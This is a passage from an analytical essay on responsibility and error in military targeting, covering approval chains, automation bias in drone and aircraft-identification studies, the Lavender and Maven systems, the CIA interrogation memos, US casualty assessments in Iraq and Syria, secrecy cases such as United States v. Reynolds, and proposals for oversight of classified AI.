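Grzyb and Dolinski tested this more directly by trying to change how responsible people felt. In their own experiment, half of 80 volunteers taught the learner the word pairs before testing him, while the rest only tested him. They expected those who had taught him to feel partly responsible for his mistakes and so be more reluctant to punish him. In the group that had taught, 9 of 40 refused to go to 150 volts, where the experiment ended, compared with 4 of 40 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. They would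 have needed about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The experimenter had to prompt those who had taught more often, which suggests some reluctance. If the effect is real, an officer who has worked on a target file from the start may hesitate more than one who sees only a summary.

An armed force could run a better test in a training exercise. It would give experienced staff realistic strike files, a few of which contain a planted error, such as a school listed as a barracks. Half, chosen at random, would have to answer by name for the whole strike, and the others only for the item they certify. Some files would carry a senior officer's endorsement, and some would come from software rather than a human analyst. The researchers would count how many people looked for newer evidence, how many errors they caught, and how often they needlessly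 sent back a sound file.

If staff searched less after a superior had endorsed a file, Bauman, Kelman and Hamilton would be right about the effect of hierarchy. If staff who had to answer for the whole strike caught more errors, defenders of the chain of command would have evidence that clear responsibility works, and a reason to divide it among fewer offices. If the source of the file were the only thing that made a difference, the problem would lie mainly with the machine.

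## Do more layers of approval catch more errors?

An extra reviewer helps only by noticing errors that the earlier reviewers missed. In theory, a few independent reviewers should catch almost every error. The gains in experiments are smaller, but a second reviewer usually helps, even one who checks a little less carefully. The main exception is when the error is in a record that every reviewer trusts.

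### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the target files they check. Using this rate, Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that two independent reviewers should catch 91% of errors and three should catch 97.3%. Four would miss only 0.8% (0.3^4).

But suppose half of all errors are in a database that all four reviewers trust. They will miss all of those and 0.8% of the rest, about 50% in total, and adding ten more reviewers would hardly change this. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-mode failure. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner blew apart, and the debris disabled all three of its hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back each other up. An out-of-date target record, the kind of error reported at Minab, can likewise get past every reviewer in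 an approval chain.

Reviewers may also relax because they know that others are checking. If each of the four catches only 20% of errors, together they miss 0.8^4, or 41%, which is more than the 30% that one careful reviewer misses. They would have to relax a great deal for this to happen, though, because four reviewers still beat one careful reviewer as long as each catches more than about 26%.

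These calculations assume that all the reviewers check the same thing, but in an American approval chain most of them check different things. Six people can sign off on a strike when only two or three of them have checked what the target building is.

Adding reviewers also increases the number of valid targets that are wrongly rejected. If any reviewer can stop a strike, and each independently rejects 5% of valid targets, four reviewers will together stop about 19% of them. Commanders who lose that many valid targets may start to discourage objections.

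### When several people notice the same problem

Even if several reviewers notice that something is wrong, each may leave it to the others to speak up. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. Everyone in a group loses an amount *b* if nobody objects. Anyone who objects takes a smaller penalty *c*, such as an argument with a superior officer. A person alone would always object, because *c* is less than *b*, but in a group each person would prefer someone else to do it.

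Suppose everyone stays silent with the same probability *q*. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, so objecting and staying silent must lead to the same average loss. A person who objects always loses *c*, while a person who stays silent loses *b* only if the other *n* − 1 people are silent too. So *c* = *b* × *q*^(*n* − 1), which makes *q* equal to (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* people stay silent is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

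If objecting costs a fifth of what everyone loses through silence, the formula gives these results:

| People who notice the problem | Chance that each objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

According to the model, then, adding witnesses makes silence more likely, although the chance never rises above 20%.

Real groups behaved differently in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), where 648 people played the game once for money. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. In groups of 15 with the lower cost, 20% of people volunteered, whereas the theory predicts about 5%, which would leave nearly half the groups without a volunteer. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer at either cost, but many groups of three had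 none.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. One explanation is that people's choices are partly random, and even small chances of each person volunteering add up in a large group.

This result is encouraging for approval chains, but the players had two advantages over a targeting staff. They knew that the group needed a volunteer, while a reviewer may have only a vague doubt. They also benefited when someone volunteered. An officer who stops a bad strike saves strangers in another country, but may gain nothing personally and be seen as difficult. If objecting would hurt each officer more than staying silent, then under the model nobody will object, however many people notice the problem.

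Making it easier to object would therefore help more than adding reviewers. If the burden of objecting fell from a fifth of the loss to a twentieth, the predicted chance that all five people stay silent would drop from 13% to about 2%.

### People who check each other's work

People may also check less carefully when they know others are checking. Psychologists call this social loafing. Some of the worst results in the experiments Cymek reviews come from pairs monitoring a machine. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked the automatic system no more than one person did alone.

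A reviewer's reputation also affects how carefully the next person checks. In another study, people checked a document after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer had been less reliable. In interviews, hospital staff who double-check drug doses described skipping the second check when they were in a hurry and deferring to senior colleagues.

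Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare letter E, a task similar to reading mammograms. In the first experiment, two partners searched the same images one after the other without seeing each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate should find about 65% between them, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing.

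In the second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from a partner, which Cymek had scripted to make the partner seem very reliable. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first searchers. In the last quarter of the task the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired. The second searchers then found 34% of the letters, about as many as people who had worked alone throughout. Pairs found 67%, so the second check was still worth having. The second searchers also raised far fewer false alarms than the first.

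The participants risked nothing by missing a letter, and they were not reviewing a queue of strikes. But the drop in effort was far smaller than the fall from 70% to 20% that would make four reviewers worse than one. The chemical plant is closer to that case, and it may be the better comparison for staff who supervise targeting software.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is a well-known critic of adding people to improve safety. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that posting more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. A new guard might secretly work for terrorists, guards might shirk because they rely on each other, and managers who feel safer might take bigger risks.

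The numbers behind the shirking argument are only an illustration. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are better than one, four are about as good as one, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points each time. If each new guard instead makes the others 15% less effective than they were, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and never collapses. If each new guard makes the others only 5% less effective, the peak is nearly 100%. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how much guards shirk, and suggested measuring it in mock attacks.

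Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's argument on a computer and found that disloyal guards could make a larger force less secure. Shirking mostly wasted effort and made the problem of disloyal guards worse. The simulation uses Sagan's assumptions, so it tests his logic, not how real guards behave. The comparison with targeting is also loose, because an extra reviewer is much less dangerous than an extra armed guard. Sagan's point about feeling safer may apply more directly, because a commander who believes that five offices have checked a target has less reason to question it.

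### Trusting a machine's answer

Automation bias could weaken a human reviewer's judgment in the same way as trust in a colleague. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were in fact random.

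When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67% in the second, which had 423. They went against their original judgment on whether to fire in 62% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After the robot disagreed, the accuracy of their identifications fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. A machine that only displayed text had almost as much influence as a humanlike robot.

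The participants had understandable reasons to follow the robot. They were unsure of their memories, nobody told them whether they had been right, and they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. If it had been, following it would have been sensible. The study also had no human adviser, so it can't show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. And as Holbrook and colleagues stress, the task was very different from real targeting, in which staff can re-examine the evidence.

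Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compared human and machine advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then heard from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most judged it more accurately.

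In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates from the paper's statistical model were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

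The cadets also switched more often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they heard that it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or a machine made almost no difference (6.1% and 6.5%). This suggests that machines are not a special problem and that an army should worry about misplaced trust in any source.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier trials each, and AI gave the advice in about 44% of trials, which comes to about 519. The paper's total is 516, nearly all of them. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian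 airliner in 1988 after its crew overruled a combat system that had identified the plane correctly.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that training caused the difference. The cadets also started out better at recognizing the aircraft, though the statistical model adjusts for this, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a problem when the software raises no alarm, which is the situation a reviewer would face if an entry were missing from a no-strike list.

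People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often said that a computer couldn't understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. Such scepticism offers little protection against a mislabelled building, because the reviewer would be relying on the machine for a fact.

More accurate software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has agreed with 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

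### Lavender and the pace of targeting

The best-known wartime account of this concerns Israel's Lavender system. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". The same source described personally spending 20 seconds on each target. +972 didn't name its sources.

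The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Directives may require an independent examination, while officers in a hurry may spend only 20 seconds on it. A database that cross-references intelligence can still supply the names. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

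Later evidence has not settled the matter. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, conclude that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. If so, the people who set that standard are mainly responsible, rather than the reviewers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

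Several layers of approval can share one error. Another Israeli tool used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. But Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that many people couldn't charge their phones after Israel cut Gaza's power lines and the only power station stopped working. The war had also badly damaged the phone network. A crowded district could therefore look almost empty, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who used the same estimate would all make the same mistake.

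American forces have also become much faster. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days during the war with Iran.

Reviewers may have spent more than three minutes on each target, even though the average was one target every three minutes. Twenty teams working in parallel could each have spent nearly an hour on a target, and staff may have prepared some of the files months earlier. No public figures show how long reviewers spent on each file or how many they rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether the American process checked targets much faster or simply checked them less.

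### What makes a layer independent

Pairs did best in Cymek's experiments when neither partner saw the other's marks. An armed force could copy this by having a second analyst identify a building without seeing the file's label for it. This would take longer and probably produce more false alarms, so it may suit planned strikes on fixed targets better than urgent ones.

Even a blind second check helps little if both analysts consult the same database. Someone in the chain has to look at different evidence, such as a photograph from last week or a report from a person who has recently seen the building. In the example of the three offices that approved a strike on a reopened community centre, a fourth approval based on the same file would not have stopped the strike, but a recent photograph could have shown that the centre was in use and saved the children.

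A reviewer also needs enough authority to stop the strike. The United States requires two people to be present for some critical tasks with nuclear weapons so that no one can act alone. Bunn notes that Russia's guards use three.

People also try harder when others can see what they contributed. *Lean back or lean in?*, a 2023 study of people working with robots, predicts that team members will make less effort when nobody can trace the result to any one of them. If the record of a strike showed which office had verified the building's use, and how, each office would find it harder to assume that another had done it.

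Software designers can help by asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced overtrust. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own research also answered before the robot did and still changed their minds most of the time, so asking people first probably works only if they have good evidence for their answer.

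People are also bad at finding things they rarely see. Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their machines sometimes insert a fake one into the X-ray image to keep them looking. A targeting staff could similarly plant false target files, provided that someone reliably removed them before a crew took off. It could then measure how many errors each office catches, a figure that Marta Bo and other critics have been unable to find.

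## Do official records and secrecy expose failures or hide them?

Armed forces publish little about their own mistakes, so outsiders rely on records that leak or that lawsuits force into the open. Those records contain plenty of evidence of carelessness, but they have rarely led anyone to assign blame. This is partly because officials write some of them to protect people, and partly because those with the most reason to read them often can't.

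### Permission written in advance

A document written before an act can protect the people who rely on it. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it described as a senior member of al-Qaeda. Torture is a crime under American law. In a draft letter to the attorney general, released as the CIA's *Eyes Only* (2016), an agency lawyer conceded that some of the methods "normally would appear to be prohibited" and asked for a formal promise, in advance, not to prosecute anyone who used them. The Hill's *CIA considered requesting advance immunity for enhanced interrogations* dates the draft to July 2002.

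John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, made a similar request in person on 13 July. He later told the Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office, that he wanted "maximum legal protection" for CIA officers. The head of the department's criminal division flatly refused. An FBI official at the meeting said the bureau would not take part in such interrogations, even if they were legal.

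Rizzo did get a letter, dated the same day, from John Yoo, a lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel. Torture requires specific intent to cause severe pain or suffering, and Yoo explained that good faith can negate this intent. Officials who honestly believed a method would cause no lasting mental harm would not be guilty of torture. They could support that belief by reviewing the professional literature, consulting experts or drawing on past experience. Yoo was in effect telling the CIA what to put on file before the interrogation so that its officers would have a defence afterwards.

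On 1 August Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, signed two memos. One interpreted the torture statute, and the other, which was classified, covered the specific methods for Abu Zubaydah. In a July draft of the first memo, Yoo and a colleague had defined physical torture as pain so intense that serious injury, such as organ failure, would probably accompany it. They based this definition on laws about health benefits, which list severe pain as a possible sign of a medical emergency.

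The memos protected the interrogators. The memo on the torture statute leaked in 2004. The Obama administration released the classified memo in 2009, along with later memos from 2005. Attorney General Eric Holder said then that it would be unfair to prosecute people for conduct "sanctioned in advance" by the Justice Department (PBS NewsHour, *Memos Shed New Light on CIA Interrogation Tactics*, 2009). A federal prosecutor, John Durham, therefore looked mainly at methods that the lawyers had not approved. He examined the CIA's possible involvement with 101 detainees and opened full investigations into two deaths. The department closed both investigations in 2012 without charges, citing a lack of admissible evidence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation*).

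The lawyers, whose approval the interrogators could cite in their own defense, escaped discipline too. The ethics office concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct by failing to give thorough and candid advice. Margolis, a senior official, rejected that finding in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010) because the office had not identified a clear and known standard that they had broken, but he added that he was not endorsing their work.

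Congress had meanwhile written a similar protection into section 1004 of the *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005*. It gives American personnel a defence if they used interrogation practices that officials had authorized and judged lawful at the time, provided they did not know the practices were unlawful and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in deciding what such a person would have known. In 2006 Congress extended the defence to certain war-crimes prosecutions for acts going back to 11 September 2001.

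Some protection of this kind is fair. An interrogator without legal training who asks the government's lawyers whether a method is legal should be able to trust the answer. But the people who want permission may influence the advice. Rizzo thought the first memo's reading of the law was very aggressive, yet he raised no specific objection, because the CIA welcomed a broad view of what it could do.

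The statute covers only detention and interrogation. But an officer who approves a mistaken strike can make a similar argument, since a military lawyer has usually advised on the target. The officer may have a better excuse than the interrogators, who knew what they were doing to the prisoner. If the officer knew only what was in the target file, investigators have to find out why the file was wrong.

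### Files that predicted no deaths

A collateral damage estimate covers only the civilians whom someone has noticed or thought to look for. An estimate of zero may mean that analysts watched a building for weeks and saw only fighters, or that they glanced at it and saw nobody. A commander who sees only the number can't tell how carefully they looked.

Azmat Khan of The New York Times spent years comparing such predictions with what happened on the ground in the air war against Islamic State (ISIS). In articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, she reported that analysts sometimes relied on a video scan of the area as short as 11 seconds.

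In March 2016 American officers planned a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Yabisat, a district of Mosul, Iraq. Surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target. Officers classified the children as "transient", meaning only passing through, and decided that a strike at night wouldn't harm them. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone would be unlikely to let their children stray far, so the families probably lived at or near the site. The officers dismissed her concerns. Three days later the strike killed 21 people from one extended family, who had sat down to dinner together.

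The military's reviewers mentioned her warning but concluded that the intelligence had shown no "civilian pattern of life" and that the strike had fully complied with the law of war. They did recommend a full investigation of how analysts had studied the target.

American specialists planning a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq, reworked their choice of munitions until their model predicted zero civilian deaths. They needed that result because the Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs, carried out only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians. There were occupied flats near the factory, and displaced families had moved into empty buildings around it. The bombs set off the explosives inside the factory, and the shock wave spread more than 750 feet. As many as 70 people died.

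A review can also miss an error in the estimate. In January 2017, planners expected no civilian casualties from a preplanned strike on a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, but it killed 16 civilians. Reviewers had 82 seconds of video taken after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths only in September 2020, after Khan's newspaper had pressed it for years. The review was poorly suited to catching the planners' mistake because planners and reviewers had both relied on a view from the air.

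### What the casualty files asked

The Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 internal military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The files cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018.

| In the 1,311 files | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports of civilian casualties judged credible | 216 |
| Cases in which investigators visited the site | 1 |
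| Cases in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses | 2 |
| "Possible violations" of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Findings of wrongdoing or disciplinary action | 0 |

The military's framing of the question helps to explain the zero. Assessors had to decide whether it was "more likely than not" that a strike had caused civilian casualties, and they could do so honestly without considering whether anyone had made a mistake. The forms had no boxes for the specific factors behind a fatal error, and the few fields for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted. In many cases the command that had approved the strike also examined it.

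More than half of the rejected reports failed because assessors could not match them to a strike in the military's logs, or found too many possible matches. The logs were often incomplete or inaccurate, and the coalition often knew it. One officer checking a report of a strike on a funeral searched for strikes on the nearest cemetery, but the bomb had hit mourners at a family's house.

Poor records can also distort what an armed force learns about its errors. In its files, the military attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification. Khan and her colleagues found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the places they visited, and that those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. Those places were not a random sample, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a reviewer who never visits the site will have trouble discovering that a person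 recorded as a fighter was a civilian.

The Pentagon's spokesman for the region, Captain Bill Urban, replied that investigators often can't visit sites in hostile territory. He also said that an honest mistake made with the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. The files show that officials following the main procedure for examining these deaths almost never tried to determine who was at fault. Some people may still have been punished, because The Times received fewer than half of the files and an officer's punishment might appear in a different record.

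Some of the files did show what went wrong. In March 2017, strikes on several targets in Tabqa, Syria, killed at least ten civilians. Reviewers found that the intelligence on each of two supposed ISIS headquarters came from a single report that was months old. The file on one building had included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that only ISIS used it. By Thompson's criteria, whoever approved that strike without resolving the warning bears considerable responsibility. The example supports the view that full records will usually reveal someone who was careless.

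Other files support the idea that some deaths are nobody's fault. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two people were killed when they entered the target area after a weapon had been fired. A wider camera view or more drones might have saved some of them, but often nobody at the controls could have. These deaths made up only about 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged. Blameless accidents may therefore be common among mistaken strikes but cause a small share of the harm.

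Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to look for these patterns by analysing the files together for a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but almost all of his findings were cut. Lewis suspects that elaborate procedures give commanders legal and moral room to take greater risks. A former senior official in the campaign said the procedures also comforted the people involved, who could tell themselves, "We did the process."

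### The crash report that no judge read

Even a thorough record is of little use to victims who can't see it. On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force claimed that releasing the report would endanger national security. The trial judge ordered the government to show it to the court, which would decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, the judge treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded damages.

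The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. Vinson (1953), in *United States v. Reynolds*, wrote that judges must not surrender control of the evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". A department head must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and the court must decide whether the circumstances justify it. But if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone. The Court also thought the widows should have accepted the Air Force's offer to let them question the three surviving crew members. The widows later settled for 75% of the original award.

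In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered a copy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The families sued again, accusing the government of deceiving the Supreme Court.

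The plaintiffs lost their appeal. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) reasoned that the Air Force could have meant to protect information about how the B-29 worked, as well as about the electronics on board. If so, its secrecy claim was not a lie. The accident report also named the squadron and gave the altitude the mission required, and Aldisert noted that it is nearly impossible to know which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

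Even if the Air Force was honest, its secrecy claim kept evidence of negligence from the widows. Vinson himself wrote that nothing suggested the secret equipment had caused the accident. Someone could in principle have removed the mission details and given the widows the account of the engine fire, but no judge read the report to check whether this was possible. A report on a mistaken strike, such as the Minab report the Pentagon has withheld, is also likely to mix legitimate secrets with evidence of carelessness.

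### Secrets kept to avoid lawsuits

Officials have sometimes written down that they were keeping a secret for the wrong reason. During the Second World War, doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected patients with plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's work in January 1947. In a memo that year, it ordered staff not to release any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret, according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994).

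A medical official recommended releasing one of the reports on the plutonium injections because the secrecy rules seemed to allow it. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, recounts that a declassification officer overruled him in February 1947, warning of a "devastating lawsuit". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then adopted ethical rules for future experiments, including requirements that patients consent and have some chance of benefiting. It used the same rules to decide which earlier experiments it could make public, so those that broke the rules, including all seventeen plutonium injections, stayed secret.

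Since 1951, presidential orders have limited classification to matters of national security. But in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to keep details of the injections secret, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Chapter 13*. The committee, a presidential inquiry of the 1990s, also accepted that some secrecy had been justified in many cases. Its members could tell the good reasons from the bad ones because officials in 1947 had recorded their reasons so frankly. An official who classifies a strike report today to avoid embarrassment would probably give national security as the reason.

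### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI will make secret decisions even harder to check. In her 2025 book, she calls the problem a double black box. The outer box is the institution, whose decisions are classified. The inner box is the software, whose recommendations even its users and programmers may be unable to explain.

Secrecy and opaque software obstruct oversight more together than either does alone. If a secret agency relied only on human analysts, an inspector with a security clearance could ask them for their reasons. If a hospital used opaque software, outside experts could test it on known cases and publish the results. With a classified targeting system, the inspector may find that nobody there can explain why the software chose a particular house, and outside experts have no access to test it.

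Deeks writes that a government lawyer will have difficulty tracing the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Deeks also writes that members of Congress may not know which incidents to investigate, because they may not learn that software contributed to a mistaken strike.

Deeks admits that no single remedy will be enough. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she proposes that Congress regulate high-risk military and intelligence AI with a statute modelled on the one for covert operations. Congress could also set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Within the government, lawyers would help decide whether to use a system and what data it should rely on, and several agencies would review the riskiest tools together. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarizes a March lecture in which Deeks suggested that the president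 should have to sign off on high-risk uses. This would make an identifiable person responsible for the decision to use a system, but a president who approves a targeting system will know nothing about most of the buildings it later recommends as targets.

Deeks also hopes allies and technology companies will act as checks. Allies may refuse to share intelligence or join an operation if they distrust an American system, and technology companies know how their products work. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, doubts that the companies will help, because they have pushed hard for the government to adopt AI and often warn against regulating it.

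Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, also objects that the covert-operations model assumes officials can report actions one at a time. Targeting software may run all day and contribute to hundreds of decisions, so Congress would have to specify which decisions it wants to hear about. Legislators might then need to see training data or simulations, and it is unclear whether they or their staff could understand them.

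### Legitimate secrets and cleared overseers

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a strike record secret. A target file can reveal what a drone's camera can see, whose phone an agency is tapping or which neighbour is an informant. The file on Yabisat drew on the interrogation of a captured ISIS operative. Allies also share intelligence on the understanding that it will stay secret. When the government released the interrogation memos, former CIA director Michael Hayden warned that foreign partners would be less willing to cooperate.

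Details that are harmless alone can be dangerous when combined. An enemy may learn little from one report of the time between spotting a vehicle and hitting it, but could work out from a hundred such reports which vehicles are safe and for how long.

Defenders of secrecy can also point out that inspectors general, congressional committees and government lawyers can read classified records that the public can't. The ethics office that investigated Yoo and Bybee read a secret CIA account of the July 2002 meeting, although the CIA let the office's staff take notes but not copies. The staff also traced the memos through several drafts. Secrecy didn't stop the investigators from reaching a harsh conclusion, but a senior official in their own department rejected it.

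Officials with access to classified records can also miss failures that outsiders find. In May 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general completed a classified report on whether the military struck only valid targets. According to a redacted version, the inspector general found the targeting process sound. Seven months later, The Times published what the military's own files contained. Overseers need staff as well as clearances, and Patel wrote in July 2025 that the Trump administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff.

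Some records are secret only because the classification system works badly. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force acknowledged frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that in October the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify information. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, thinks automation could reduce these mistakes but might also make new ones faster. If the trial succeeds, software could eventually influence which records of AI-supported strikes the public may see.

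### Clicks and reasons

Heller and Filler expect digital logs to make decisions easier to trace. They have a point, because human memory is unreliable. When the ethics office asked who had written the torture memo's section on possible legal defences, Yoo first thought that a colleague might have worked on it. After investigators showed him the draft, he said, "I think I wrote this." He, his colleague and the White House counsel could not recall what they had discussed at a meeting on 16 July 2002, and nobody remembered why the plan for the memo had changed. But investigators could narrow down when it changed, because an email from 15 July showed that Yoo had not planned to cover such defences, and a dated draft showed that work on them had begun by 17 July.

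Targeting software could automatically keep a far more complete record, including which version was running, what data it used, what it recommended, who opened the file and for how long. Investigators might then run the same version on the same data to see whether the error recurs. If a reviewer using a system like Lavender spent 20 seconds on a name, investigators could see that in the log instead of having to rely on anonymous sources.

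But a log of this kind records actions without the reasons for them. An officer who studied a photograph for ten minutes would produce the same entry as one who left it open during lunch. For the Yabisat strike, a log of clicks would show that officers opened the file, watched the video and approved the target, but not that they had seen the children and decided the children were only passing through. It would also omit a colleague's disagreement, which investigators know about because someone wrote it down.

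An armed force could require officers to type a reason for each approval, but an officer who gets a new target every few minutes might paste in the same sentence each time. Officers who expect prosecutors to read the log might also write to protect themselves, as the CIA's lawyers did before the interrogations. It might be more useful to require facts that are harder to fake, such as the date of the latest photograph and the name of anyone who objected. The neural network can't supply a reason for recommending the target, so investigators would still have to infer one.

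Whoever controls the log can also decide what goes into it. An analyst who recorded strikes for the American military told The Times that superiors would "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. Units sometimes couldn't find their footage or had failed to preserve it. Software that saves everything by default would make it harder to keep evidence out of the record, if the unit can't switch it off or delete what it saves.

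Who can read the records matters as much as how complete they are. If only the unit that carried out the strike can read the log, it will be investigating itself, as many units did in Iraq and Syria. An inspector general with a copy could compare hundreds of strikes and notice that one office approves everything within seconds. The victims' families need less information, mainly why someone bombed their house and whether anyone had warned against it. An official could often tell them this without describing any sensors.

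## Who was held accountable for earlier authorized harms?

Investigators have reconstructed a few wrongful attacks in enough detail to show who approved them, what went wrong and what happened to the people involved. Six of the best known range from a massacre in Vietnam in 1968 to a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Inquiries found many mistakes in nearly all of them, but only one person was convicted of a crime.

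### A massacre and a claim of orders

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The US Army counted 347 dead, and a Vietnamese memorial lists 504. Commanders had approved an attack on an enemy battalion they believed was there, and intelligence officers had told them the civilians would have left for market.

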